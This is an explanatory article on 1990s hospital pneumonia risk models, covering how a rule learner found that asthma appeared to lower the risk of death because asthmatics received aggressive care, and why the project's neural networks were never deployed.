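# The asthma rule in pneumonia risk prediction: how 1990s hospital models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

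## Pneumonia, the choice between hospital and home, and predicted risk

In the mid-1990s, a computer program in Pittsburgh that learned if-then rules from hospital records produced a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explained that fewer asthmatics died because they usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was effective. The Pittsburgh researchers had wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The rule was dangerous for that purpose because it marked asthmatics as safe to send home, when they may have survived only because they were in hospital.

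Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs. Doctors call it community-acquired when the patient caught it outside hospital, as every patient in the Pittsburgh records did. It was and still is common and expensive. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reported over 3 million cases a year in the United States in the late 1980s, with over 900,000 hospital admissions and more than $3 billion in health-care costs in 1987. Estimates differed even then, and *Pneumonia* (1997), a summary from AHRQ, the US government's health-care research agency, gives 4 million cases but only about 600,000 admissions. *Updates in Community Acquired Pneumonia* (Stiller, 2025) gives a more recent figure of 1.5 million admissions a year.

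### The admission decision

A physician who has diagnosed pneumonia must decide whether to treat the patient at home, on a hospital ward or in an intensive care unit. She has to decide early, using what an emergency department can readily find out, such as the patient's age, other illnesses, breathing rate, blood pressure and state of mind, and the results of some blood tests and a chest X-ray. Most patients recover, but about 11% of the inpatients in the Pittsburgh records died, and it is often hard to tell on the first day who is in danger.

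In the 1990s physicians had little to guide them in deciding whether to treat a pneumonia patient in hospital or at home. Hospitalization rates varied a good deal, and *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble, Yealy and colleagues, 1997) attributed part of the variation to uncertainty about how ill patients were when they arrived. According to AHRQ, physicians also tended to overestimate the risk of death, and so admitted many people who would have done just as well at home. From a study of 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, the researchers projected that 26 to 31% of those in hospital could have been outpatients, and that another 13 to 19% needed only a brief stay for observation. The researchers had built the prediction model behind these figures themselves, and AHRQ wanted trials before it would firmly recommend the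 model. Even half of the 26% estimate would have meant about 78,000 fewer admissions a year, based on AHRQ's count of 600,000.

Treating pneumonia at home saves money by avoiding a hospital stay. Inpatient care makes up roughly 80 to 95% of the direct medical cost of pneumonia in the United States, most of it for room and board, according to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2020). Home can also be safer, since hospitals expose patients to infections they would not encounter at home. Caruana and colleagues point to this danger for people with impaired immune systems, and say that outpatient treatment of low-risk patients is safer as well as cheaper. Most low-risk patients also prefer to be treated at home, though physicians in the 1990s generally did not ask them.

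All of this depends on the patient really being at low risk. Admitting someone who would have recovered at home wastes money and carries some risk of infection, but sending home someone who needed the hospital can kill them. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the imbalance with a table that weights wrongly choosing home ten times as heavily as wrongly choosing hospital. The clinicians on the project wanted a model whose "low risk" patients had a death rate of only about 1%. They imagined a physician consulting it when in doubt, and ideally it would be simple enough for her to do the calculation on paper.

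Physicians now have a similar tool, the Pneumonia Severity Index, which grew out of the work of Fine and colleagues. It gives points for age and for signs of danger. A 60-year-old man who takes 30 or more breaths a minute and has no other warning signs gets 60 points for his age and 20 for his breathing, a total of 80. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* recommends outpatient treatment for patients with 71 to 90 points, whose risk of death is below 5%, and admission from 91 points, where the risk is 5 to 15%.

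Physicians need more than a score of this kind to decide whether to admit a patient. Hatton, Atkin and colleagues (2026), in *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia and the role of Clinical Decision Support*, object that it prioritises the risk of death within 30 days, when the decision should depend on how much a particular patient stands to gain or lose from being in hospital. Someone who cannot keep food or drink down, or who is confused and cannot manage alone, may need admission whatever their score. Guidelines therefore tell physicians to combine the score with their own judgement.

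### How a model learns risk from past patients

A learning program starts with a table of past patients. Each row is a patient, and each column is a variable, meaning a single finding such as age, breathing rate or whether the patient has asthma. One more column records the outcome the model has to predict. In Pittsburgh the outcome was death in hospital. Cooper and colleagues counted patients as alive if they had been discharged or transferred, or were still living in the hospital after 60 days. The program searches for a way of combining the variables that fits the recorded outcomes. The result is a model, a procedure that takes a new patient's findings and returns a risk of death or, in some cases, just a verdict.

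A flexible program can fit past outcomes too closely by learning chance patterns among the particular patients in the table. To guard against this, researchers randomly split the table into a training set and a test set. The program learns only from the training set. The researchers then give the finished model the findings of the patients in the test set and compare its predictions with what happened to them. Cooper and colleagues put about 70% of their 14,199 cases in the training set and the rest in the test set.

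Testing a model on a random split of the data can expose patterns that arose by chance, but not patterns that would disappear if doctors treated patients differently. The test patients came from the same hospitals in the same months as the training patients, and doctors treated them in the same way. If asthmatics in the training set did well because of intensive care, so did asthmatics in the test set, and the asthma rule looks accurate there too.

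### Measuring predictions: AUC and log odds

Accuracy is a poor measure for this problem because about 89% of the patients survived. A model that predicts survival for everyone is right about 89% of the time but doesn't identify which patients are at high risk. Researchers more often report the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. For example, if 10 patients died and 90 survived, there are 900 pairs of one death and one survivor. If the model ranks 765 of these pairs correctly, counting each tie as half, its AUC is 765/900, or 0.85. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

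AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve, called the ROC curve, plots the share of deaths that the model correctly rates as high risk against the share of survivors that it wrongly rates as high risk, for every possible cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk".

The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but put many more patients below a 1% threshold for home treatment. A physician therefore needs both a good ranking and predicted risks that are about the right size.

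Many models do their arithmetic in log odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 10% has odds of 0.1/0.9, or one to nine. The natural logarithm of one ninth is −2.197, and this is the log-odds value of a 10% risk. To get from a log-odds value s back to a probability, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

With s = −2.197, e^(2.197) is 9, so p is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, which is close to the average risk in the pneumonia records. The clinicians' 1% threshold corresponds to an s of about −4.6.

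Working in log odds lets a model add and subtract the effects of different findings without producing an impossible risk, because log odds can take any value while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. But the same step in log odds changes the probability by different amounts depending on the starting risk. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a 10% risk to about 23% and a 50% risk to about 73%.

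### Logistic regression, neural networks and rules

Logistic regression is the standard method for predictions of this sort in medicine. It adds up the patient's findings, each multiplied by a weight, and reads the total as log odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The x's are the findings, and the β's are their weights, which the program estimates from the training set. For a yes-or-no finding like asthma, x is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who do not. A positive weight raises the predicted risk, and a negative weight lowers it. For example, a hypothetical weight of −0.5 on asthma would lower a patient's predicted risk from 10% to about 6%.

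A neural network passes the findings through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a smooth, curved function to the result. The findings enter at the input layer, a hidden layer recombines them, and an output unit produces the predicted risk. In training, the program goes through the past cases repeatedly and adjusts all the weights a little each time to move the output closer to the recorded outcomes. The curved functions let a network represent patterns that a single weighted sum of raw measurements cannot, such as a blood value that is dangerous when either too high or too low.

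If-then rules are closer to ordinary speech. One example from Ambrosino and colleagues assigns patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 to "low risk". Another assigns anyone with a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two readings) below 60 to "high risk". A rule learner generates many such rules from the training set, and a further step keeps a subset that works well together. The Pittsburgh system labeled each patient either low risk or high risk, without giving a probability.

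These methods differ in how easily a person can check what they have learned. A model is interpretable if someone can read its parts directly and connect them to its predictions. With logistic regression, a physician can look up asthma in the list of weights and see a minus sign. A rule about asthma is even easier to read. In a neural network, no single weight represents the effect of asthma, because the asthma input feeds into all the hidden units, which combine it with the other inputs. The Pittsburgh network had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues described neural networks as "black-box" procedures because trained networks are hard to inspect and it is hard to add medical knowledge that the records lack.

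However, a model's interpretability depends partly on its size. The rule-based models in the same study contained between 90 and 427 rules, and when rules disagreed about a patient, the system used a weighted vote. Working out what all the rules together will predict for a given patient is harder than reading a single rule.

Even in a short, clear model, a minus sign on asthma shows only how the model uses asthma, not why asthmatics in the records died less often. Caruana and colleagues caution against interpreting their own readable models causally, because the models still rest on correlations, and the apparent effect of one variable can change when researchers add or remove another and retrain the model.

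### Observed risk and risk under a stated treatment

The reason behind a death rate matters a great deal for the admission decision, because death rates in hospital records are always death rates under treatment. Suppose a hundred pneumonia patients with weak hearts arrive at a hospital. The doctors know these patients are in danger and put them all in intensive care, and two die. The group's observed risk, meaning its death rate under the care it received, is 2%. Suppose also that twenty would have died if all hundred had gone home with antibiotics. Their risk under a stated treatment, in this case care at home, is then 20%.

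Both figures can be correct because they describe the same people under different care. A physician considering sending the next such patient home needs the 20% figure, but a model trained on the hospital's records will predict a risk near 2%, because nobody in those records was treated at home.

The Pittsburgh researchers were aware of the problem. Because their records covered only inpatients, Ambrosino and colleagues labelled their model's two predictions "low risk" and "high risk" of death in hospital, instead of "home" and "admit". To turn such predictions into advice about home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying when treated in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying when treated at home. This is plausible for many patients, such as a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, who probably gains little from being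 in hospital. But it is badly wrong for the hundred patients with weak hearts, and a learning program can't tell the two cases apart from a table that lists only inpatients' condition on arrival and whether they died.

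## The Pittsburgh study: eight models built and tested on 14,199 hospital patients

The Cost-Effective Health-Care (CEHC) project, run jointly by researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, compared the pneumonia models. Cooper and fourteen co-authors came from medicine, computer science, philosophy and biostatistics. The National Science Foundation funded them under a joint initiative with the Whitaker Foundation on cost-effective health care, and the National Library of Medicine also supported them. Hospitals were starting to store clinical records on computers, and the researchers wanted to know whether newer machine-learning methods could extract more from these records than logistic regression.

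### The hospital records

The records came from MediQual, a company that had collected them to compare death rates between hospitals after allowing for how ill the patients were. Its MedisGroups database covered patients discharged from 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. Trained staff read each patient's medical record and coded more than 250 clinical findings. Cooper and colleagues used only the findings from the admission review, which took the most abnormal value of each finding during the first 48 hours. The models therefore had information that a physician doesn't have when deciding whether to admit a patient, such as a collapse in blood pressure on the second day.

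The study included adults with a main diagnosis of pneumonia who came to the hospital from home or from a nursing home. The researchers left out patients with AIDS or a positive HIV test, because their pneumonia has different causes and outcomes. They also left out anyone who had been in the hospital in the previous week or had come from another acute-care hospital, so that the study covered only first admissions for pneumonia caught outside a hospital. This left 14,199 patients.

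Clinical experts then picked 46 variables that they knew or suspected were related to death from pneumonia. Seventeen describe the patient's history, nine come from the physical examination, thirteen from laboratory tests and seven from the chest X-ray. Asthma is one of ten illnesses in the history group, and another variable counts how many of the ten a patient has, so asthma enters the data twice.

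None of the 46 variables records treatment. The nearest is whether the patient came in through the emergency room.

The outcome was death in hospital within 60 days, so a patient who died at home a week after discharge counted as a survivor. Caruana and colleagues reported 1,542 deaths, or 10.9% of the patients.

### "Normal" and "not mentioned"

The database has a flaw that affects nearly every variable. MediQual coded a finding as zero both when it was normal and when the medical record did not mention it. Cooper and colleagues point out that there is no way to tell the two cases apart afterwards.

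For some variables, most patients have a value of zero. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of the patients had a heart rate of zero, and that nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range where most people's heart rates lie. Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys are failing. The model gave these patients a lower risk. The researchers took this as a sign that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy.

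A zero for asthma means either that the patient did not have asthma or that nobody recorded it. Any comparison is therefore between patients with recorded asthma and everyone else, including an unknown number of asthmatics. If the unrecorded asthmatics were much like the recorded ones, this mixing would only make the difference between the groups look smaller. But whether staff recorded asthma may have depended on how ill the patient was. A patient who arrived confused or unconscious might not have been able to mention her asthma, and if she died, her death would count among the non-asthmatics. Enough such cases would make asthma look protective even if intensive care had done nothing. Nobody can tell from the database how often this happened.

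### The eight methods

The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The models differed greatly in size. In the table, a parameter is a number that the program estimates from the training cases.

| Method | How it makes a prediction | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Adds up weighted findings | 20 variables, with 9 extra terms for pairs of them |
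| Hierarchical mixtures of experts | Assigns each patient partly to each of four groups and averages the groups' survival rates | 20 variables, 127 parameters |
| Rule learner (RL/OP) | Takes a weighted vote among if-then rules | 35–44 variables, 90–427 rules |
| Simple Bayes | Compares how common each finding is among survivors and among those who died, treating the findings as unrelated | 20 variables, 136 parameters |
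| PCLR | Runs logistic regression on variables that a causal-discovery program has picked | 9 variables, 10 parameters |
| K2MB | Uses a small network of probabilities linking death to a few findings | 6 variables, 111 parameters |
| Neural network | Recombines all the findings in a hidden layer | 46 variables, about 600 weights |
| K-nearest neighbor | Finds the 400 most similar training patients and takes the share who died | 46 variables, all 9,847 training cases |

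The neural network had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and one output. There were more inputs than variables because 17 variables, such as age and sodium level, went in twice, once as a number and once as a category. The researchers scaled every input to run from 0 to 1, so the youngest patient in the training set had an age of 0 and the oldest an age of 1. During training, the target output was 0 for patients who had lived and 1 for those who had died. For a new patient, the output usually falls between 0 and 1, and the researchers read it as the probability of death. The program went through the training cases 20,000 times, which took about 24 hours on a workstation. The researchers chose this number of passes by training networks on one part of the training set and checking them on the rest.

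### Deaths among the predicted survivors

Cooper and colleagues compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each model rated most likely to survive, rather than by AUC, because this measure is closer to the admission decision. For most models, they sorted the 4,352 test patients by predicted risk and counted the deaths in the safest 10%, then in larger groups up to the safest 60%. The rule learner produces no probabilities to sort by, so they built a separate set of rules for each group size.

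The safest 10% of the test set is about 435 patients. Of 435 patients picked at random, about 48 would have died. Of the 435 that each of seven models ranked safest, only about two died, an error rate of about half a percent. The eighth model, K2MB, could not single out any group smaller than 36% of the patients, which the authors traced to its lack of age as a variable. For the safest 30%, about 1,300 patients, the other seven models all had error rates below 1.5%, or fewer than 20 deaths.

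### The result: no clear winner

At every group size from the safest 10% of patients to the safest 60%, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network, the mixtures of experts or logistic regression had the lowest rate at each size, but chance could easily explain every model's difference from logistic regression.

The researchers also calculated how many patients a future study would need to establish the small differences they had seen between logistic regression and the other models. The number ranged from 27,419 to almost 2.6 million, depending on the model and the group size. The mean was 450,665, about a hundred times the size of their test set.

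Some real differences appeared when the researchers repeated the test on new random splits of the data, which they did only for the neural network and K-nearest neighbor. The network did better at every group size. In the safest 30% of patients, its error rate averaged 0.9%, just within the 1% that the project's clinicians wanted, compared with 1.5% for K-nearest neighbor. Both methods did slightly worse on the new splits than on the original one, so the original test set was probably a little easier than usual.

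Logistic regression may also have had an advantage, because its developers had built it for an earlier study and had screened the candidate variables on all 14,199 patients, including those later used as test cases. The mixtures of experts and simple Bayes used the same 20 variables, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results in favor of all three models.

A larger database of the same kind would probably not have helped the neural network much, since its error rate stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 training cases. Combining models looked more promising, because they often failed on different patients. Among the safest 60%, there were 58 deaths that only one of five models had missed and 33 that all five had missed. The researchers tried four ways of combining the five models, and one did at least as well as logistic regression at every group size, but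 again the difference was too small to be reliable.

The error rates were so close that the researchers gave more weight to size, because a small model requires less information from a physician. They had already made a preliminary paper version of PCLR, which used nine variables.

### Multitask networks and the later account

Caruana, who had written the Pittsburgh paper with fourteen others, gave a different account in 2015. He and his new co-authors wrote that the project's most accurate models were multitask neural networks. They reported that the networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the other, the MedisGroups data.

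The 1997 comparison can't confirm this, because its network was trained to predict only death. Multitask networks come from separate work that Caruana, Baluja and Mitchell presented in *Using the Future to "Sort Out" the Present* at the 1995 NIPS machine-learning conference. They used the same 14,199 patients, but their network's inputs were 30 basic measurements that a physician can usually get before admission, such as age, sex and pulse. It could not use 35 laboratory results that are usually available only after admission. The models in the 1997 comparison could use laboratory results.

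The later laboratory results are still useful for training, since the database contains them for past patients. A multitask network has extra outputs for these results and learns to predict them along with the risk of death. All the outputs share the same hidden layer, so what the hidden units learn from predicting a white blood cell count is also available for predicting death. This helps because the record of who died doesn't distinguish patients who nearly died from other survivors. Laboratory results are more fine-grained, and Caruana (2000) explained in *Learning From Imbalanced Data* that some of them are normal in most well patients and unusual in seriously ill ones. A physician using the trained network on a new patient enters the 30 measurements and ignores the extra outputs.

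The extra outputs appear to help because of the information in the extra results, rather than, for instance, by adding noise that stops the network from fitting the training cases too closely. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, tested this by shuffling the extra results among the patients, so that each patient had someone else's, and found that the benefit disappeared.

### Rankprop

The same researchers also changed the network's training target. In ordinary training, the target is 0 for every patient who survived and 1 for every patient who died. Two patients with nearly the same findings can then have opposite targets because one of them was unlucky, and the network has to learn a complicated function to fit both. But finding the safest patients only requires ranking patients by risk.

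Their method, Rankprop, replaces the 0s and 1s with positions in a ranking. After each pass through the training cases, the program ranks all the survivors below all the patients who died, and orders each group by the network's current predictions. It then spreads the targets evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 along this ranking, so that a frail survivor no longer has the same target as a robust one, and trains the network on them for another pass. With 890 survivors and 110 deaths, for example, the survivor with the lowest predicted risk gets a target of 0.25, and the survivor with the highest gets about 0.69, just below the lowest target among the deaths.

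The output of such a network ranks patients by risk but does not give their probability of death. To apply a threshold like 1%, someone has to check separately what share of the patients below each output level die.

Caruana and colleagues kept the training sets small because they wanted methods that would work even where data were scarce. In each of ten trials, they trained on 1,000 patients, used another 1,000 to decide when to stop, and tested on the remaining 12,000 or so. The table gives the average death rates among the patients whom each network rated safest. The figures for Rankprop alone are from Caruana.

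| Safest share of patients | Ordinary network | Rankprop alone | Rankprop with multitask training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.40% | 0.83% | 0.74% |
| 20% | 1.90% | 1.44% | 1.27% |
| 30% | 2.52% | 2.10% | 1.97% |
| 40% | 3.40% | 2.89% | 2.69% |
| 50% | 4.21% | 3.86% | 3.64% |

Rankprop and multitask training together would cut the number of deaths among the safest 1,200 of 12,000 patients from about 17 to about 9. More than half of the improvement at every level comes from Rankprop. The further gain from multitask training is statistically significant only for the three largest groups.

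These rates are higher than those in the 1997 comparison, where the ordinary network had an average error rate of 0.1% for the safest 10% on the repeated splits. That network trained on almost ten times as many patients and also used laboratory results, so the two sets of figures are weak evidence about which kind of network is better.

They also don't account for the lead of 0.02 over logistic regression, because they are death rates rather than AUCs and compare networks with other networks. For the 0.02, Caruana and colleagues refer to a table of AUC scores that lists logistic regression at 0.843 but doesn't include a neural network. A lead of 0.02 would put the network at about 0.86. This may well be right, and may come from results that the project never published, but it can't be traced to any of these papers.

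### The second dataset: dire outcomes in the PORT study

The AUCs of 0.86 and 0.77 match results that *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported for patients in the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT) study. These 2,287 patients came from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax and, unlike the MedisGroups patients, included people whom doctors had treated at home. The researchers trained their models on 1,601 of the patients and tested them on the other 686.

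The models predicted "dire outcomes", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, shock, or respiratory or cardiac arrest. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome, and only 34 of those died. An asthmatic who went straight to intensive care with respiratory failure and recovered would count as a survivor in the MedisGroups data but as a dire outcome here. Models trained on this outcome might therefore be less likely to learn that asthma is protective.

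The best model was a network that combined Rankprop with multitask training. Its extra outputs included the length of the hospital stay, the total hospital cost and the number of days before the patient could return to household activities. It had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

However, logistic regression had done better with less data. It scored 0.829 when Cooper and colleagues trained it on 800 patients and 0.828 with 1,200, but only 0.774 with the full 1,601. They suggested that their method of selecting variables might have caused the drop. The final model had 102 variables. If dire outcomes were as common in the training set as in the test set, it had only about 184 of them to learn from, fewer than two per variable, so it could easily have picked up chance patterns. The network's lead over logistic regression is 0.034 if the earlier score of 0.829 is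 used, rather than 0.089.

Other methods came much closer to the winning multitask network. An ordinary neural network and the best version of simple Bayes both scored 0.854, and a rule learner scored 0.851 with 35 rules. None of the three was significantly worse than the multitask network. On this dataset, a set of rules short enough to read through was nearly as accurate as the best network, which averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each.

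Cooper and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2005 that small gains in accuracy were worth pursuing for a disease as common as pneumonia. With a suitable threshold, using their best network's predictions would have sent 394 of the test patients home, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, also with five dire outcomes. The same reduction in admissions across emergency departments in the United States would have saved about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. This estimate assumes that the 132 patients whom doctors had treated in hospital, but who would have been sent home based on the network's predictions, would have done just as well at home.

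## How the rule learner found the asthma rule, and why the neural networks were not used

The project's neural networks were never used to advise physicians about real patients. Caruana and colleagues traced the decision not to use them to a rule found by a different, less accurate program, the rule learner RL/OP. RL (Rule Learner) searched the training cases for if-then rules and kept all those that looked good enough. OP (Optimizer) then picked a subset of them, taking into account how serious each kind of mistake would be.

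### How RL searched for rules

An RL rule has one or more conditions and a prediction that the patient will live or die. Each condition pairs a variable with a value or a range, such as "age over 80". For measurements like blood pressure, RL set a separate cut-off for each rule. It began with rules that had few conditions and so covered many patients, then added conditions to narrow them down. "If the patient has asthma, predict survival" has only one condition, so a search of this kind tries it early, before narrower rules such as "asthma and under 50".

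RL kept a rule only if its strength was above a set threshold and it covered at least one training patient not covered by the rules already found. The second requirement stopped RL from collecting many variations on the same rule. It also meant that RL could leave out a real pattern if other rules already covered the same patients, so its output was not a complete list of the patterns in the records.

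RL measured a rule's strength with a "certainty factor". Cooper and colleagues give no formula for it, but they say it depends on how many correct and incorrect predictions the rule makes and on how common each outcome is in the training data. Without the adjustment for outcome frequency, a useless rule that predicted survival for everyone born on a Tuesday would have a strength of about 0.89, the overall survival rate.

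An invented example shows how asthma could pass. Suppose there are 10,000 training patients, of whom 8,900 survived and 1,100 died. Of the 756 with recorded asthma, 712 survived and 44 died. The asthmatics' death rate is then 5.8%, compared with 11.4% for everyone else. One simple way to allow for the large number of survivors, though not necessarily the way RL did it, is to compare the share of all survivors that the rule covers with the share of all deaths that it covers. Here the rule covers 712 of 8,900 survivors, or 8%, and 44 of 1,100 deaths, or 4%:

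strength = 8 / (8 + 4) = 0.67

The Tuesday rule would get about 0.5 on this measure, since it covers the same share of survivors as of deaths. The asthma rule gets 0.67 regardless of why the asthmatics survived, so it passes a threshold of 0.60 but not one of 0.80.

The researchers ran RL four times, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and merged the results into a pool of 738 rules. Each run took about an hour. With the invented numbers, the asthma rule would have entered the pool only through the run at 0.60, the most lenient threshold.

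### Choosing rules by the cost of mistakes

OP first put the rules in order. It rated each rule by its performance on the training patients and by how serious each of the two kinds of mistake was, and put the best rule at the top of a list. It then rated the remaining rules again, giving more weight to the patients the listed rules had got wrong, and added the best one. It repeated this step to build the rest of the list.

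Next, OP tried longer and longer portions of the list on the training patients, starting with no rules, then the first rule, then the first two, and so on. It chose the portion with the lowest total cost. OP labeled patients "high risk" when no rule covered them or when the rules for and against them tied, so with no rules, every patient was "high risk".

Labeling a survivor "high risk" carried a penalty of 1, and labeling a patient who died "low risk" carried a penalty larger by a factor that the researchers could set, called the cost ratio. In the invented example, labeling everyone "high risk" gives a total penalty of 8,900, one for each survivor. Adding the asthma rule on its own corrects the label of 712 survivors but mislabels 44 patients who died. At a cost ratio of 10, the rule takes 712 off the total and adds 440, so it is worth including. At a ratio of 30, it adds 1,320, much more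 than it takes off. The break-even ratio is about 16.

A rule that does more harm than good on its own can still be useful in a set, because other rules can overrule it. When rules disagreed about a patient, OP added up the strengths of the rules on each side and went with the larger total. Suppose that rules about signs such as low blood pressure and confusion overrule the asthma rule for 34 of the 44 asthmatics who died and 100 of those who survived. The asthma rule then correctly labels 612 survivors and mislabels 10 patients who died. At a ratio of 30, those 10 errors count as 300, which is less than the 612 errors the rule prevents.

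Voting also affects which asthmatics the rule would put in danger. An asthmatic with a systolic blood pressure below 60 would probably still be "high risk", since a strong rule about blood pressure would outvote the asthma rule. But if no other rule covers an asthmatic, the asthma rule alone changes her prediction from the default of "high risk" to "low risk".

Ambrosino and colleagues made "high risk" the default because they reasoned that labelling every patient high risk had a lower total misclassification cost than labelling every patient low risk. The training set had 8,756 survivors and 1,091 deaths, so this is true only at cost ratios above about 8. They used the same default at lower ratios too, but the ratios that interested the clinicians were well above 8.

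### From a cost ratio of 1 to a cost ratio of 80

Each level of caution needed its own set of rules, so Ambrosino and colleagues ran OP at ratios from 1 to 80 and tested each set on the 4,352 test patients. The table gives five of the seventeen results they reported.

| Cost ratio | Patients labeled "low risk" | Deaths among them | Death rate among them | Accuracy over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
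| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 9.8% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 3.0% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 1,978 | 35 | 1.8% | 54.2% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 1.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 | 1 | 0.3% | 16.9% |

When both mistakes are weighted equally, the rules label nearly everyone "low risk" and miss 422 of the 451 deaths. Their accuracy is 89.9%, barely better than the 89.6% from predicting that every patient survives. When a missed death is weighted 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, the rules meet the clinicians' target of about 1% deaths among "low risk" patients and still put 35% of all patients in that group. They also label 2,395 survivors "high risk", which halves their accuracy, so choosing models by accuracy would have favored the one least useful to a physician.

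All these deaths occurred in hospital, so Ambrosino and colleagues also planned to test the chosen model on patients in the PORT study.

### Finding one rule among hundreds

The six sets of rules in the 1997 comparison averaged 204 rules and about 475 conditions each, or a little over two conditions per rule. A person can read through a list of that length, but a bad rule will be caught only if someone does read it and recognizes that the rule is bad.

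In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a conference talk, Caruana (2017) recalled that the program learned the asthma rule one night and that the researchers asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting. He remarked that nobody needs a background in medicine to find it odd that asthma would protect people from dying of a lung infection. A misplaced cut-off for sodium, or a rule that combined three laboratory results in a misleading way, would have been much easier to overlook.

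By this account, the doctors concluded that the pattern was probably real. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, and thought most asthmatics with pneumonia had probably been admitted at once, possibly even to intensive care. They also thought that asthmatics probably pay more attention to their breathing than other people and so go for help sooner. On this view, asthmatics did well because they got to care early and staff then treated them aggressively as high-risk patients.

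This is more cautious than the 2015 paper, in which Caruana and colleagues stated without a "probably" that asthmatics usually went directly to intensive care, and didn't mention that they might have come in earlier. The difference matters because the doctors were judging what had most likely happened in 78 hospitals several years before. They could not have checked this in the 46 variables the models used, none of which recorded treatment.

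### What the papers of the 1990s record

The 1995 and 1997 papers on RL/OP both list asthma among the variables, but neither prints the asthma rule or mentions a surprising rule or a discussion with doctors about one.

The 2015 paper gives the rule as a short logical formula with an arrow from "has asthma" to "lower risk". This is probably a paraphrase of the program's output, because RL's rules predicted whether a patient would live or die, whereas "lower risk" compares asthmatics with other patients. Caruana and colleagues wrote only that the rule came from "one of the pneumonia datasets". They found the same pattern when they trained a new model on the MedisGroups records, so those records could have produced the rule, but the paper doesn't rule out the PORT data.

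If the asthma rule was published before 2015, one likely place is *The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning of rule-based models* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999), a conference paper by two members of the project. Its topic is relevant because the project needed physicians' knowledge to recognize the rule as dangerous. A grant from NIH (1999), the US government's medical research agency, also paid for three years of related research, mainly on pneumonia data that the applicants already had. The research included tests of criteria for judging the models and discoveries that learning programs produce.

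The pattern therefore has better support than the story of its discovery. Anyone with the MedisGroups records can look for the pattern, and the 2015 re-analysis found it. The account of the night, the meeting and the doctors' reasoning depends on the memory of Caruana, who wrote it down about twenty years later. He is the only person who co-wrote both the 1997 and the 2015 papers. Nothing in the earlier papers contradicts him, and RL would find this sort of rule if asthmatics died less often.

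### Why the networks stayed out of the planned trial

The researchers hoped to run a clinical trial in which a model would predict patients' risk before doctors decided whether to admit them. The neural networks were strong candidates because they were the most accurate models, but according to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers decided against using them. The networks had learned from the same kind of records as the rule learner, so they had presumably also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew of several ways to correct this, such as retraining a network without the asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rule learner had missed and nobody knew about.

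Their hypothetical example was pregnancy, which is not one of the 46 variables. If pregnant women with pneumonia also get especially aggressive treatment, they might die less often than other patients, and a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. Fixing the asthma problem was therefore not enough, because the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. The asthma rule was noticed only because another program happened to produce it as a readable rule.

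Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it is difficult "to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned". They called this a weakness of neural networks, which they otherwise described as effective and convenient.

The argument depends on there having been dangerous patterns besides asthma, and later work on the same records gives some support for this. Caruana reported that a readable model trained on them two decades later also rated patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease as less likely to die. The rule learner had found no rules about either. He suspected that, as with asthma, these patients got care faster and were treated more aggressively, and he believed that the 1990s network had learned these patterns too. If he is right, correcting the network for asthma alone would have left at least two similar errors in place. Reading every rule would not have revealed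 them, because the rule learner had missed both patterns, perhaps because it required each new rule to cover a new patient or because the patterns were too weak to pass its thresholds.

The researchers might have been able to find such patterns in a network without understanding its weights. To test for the asthma pattern, they could have taken a few hundred patients without asthma, changed the asthma input from "no" to "yes", raised the count of illnesses by one to match, and checked whether the predicted risk went down. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned the pattern, and in 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure" of it. Neither account mentions a test like this, and the wording suggests that they were inferring the pattern from the rule. The researchers could have run the same test on each of the 46 variables. Testing combinations would have been harder,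 since there are 1,035 pairs of variables and far more groups of three. A doctor would still have had to judge whether each result was a medical fact or an effect of treatment.

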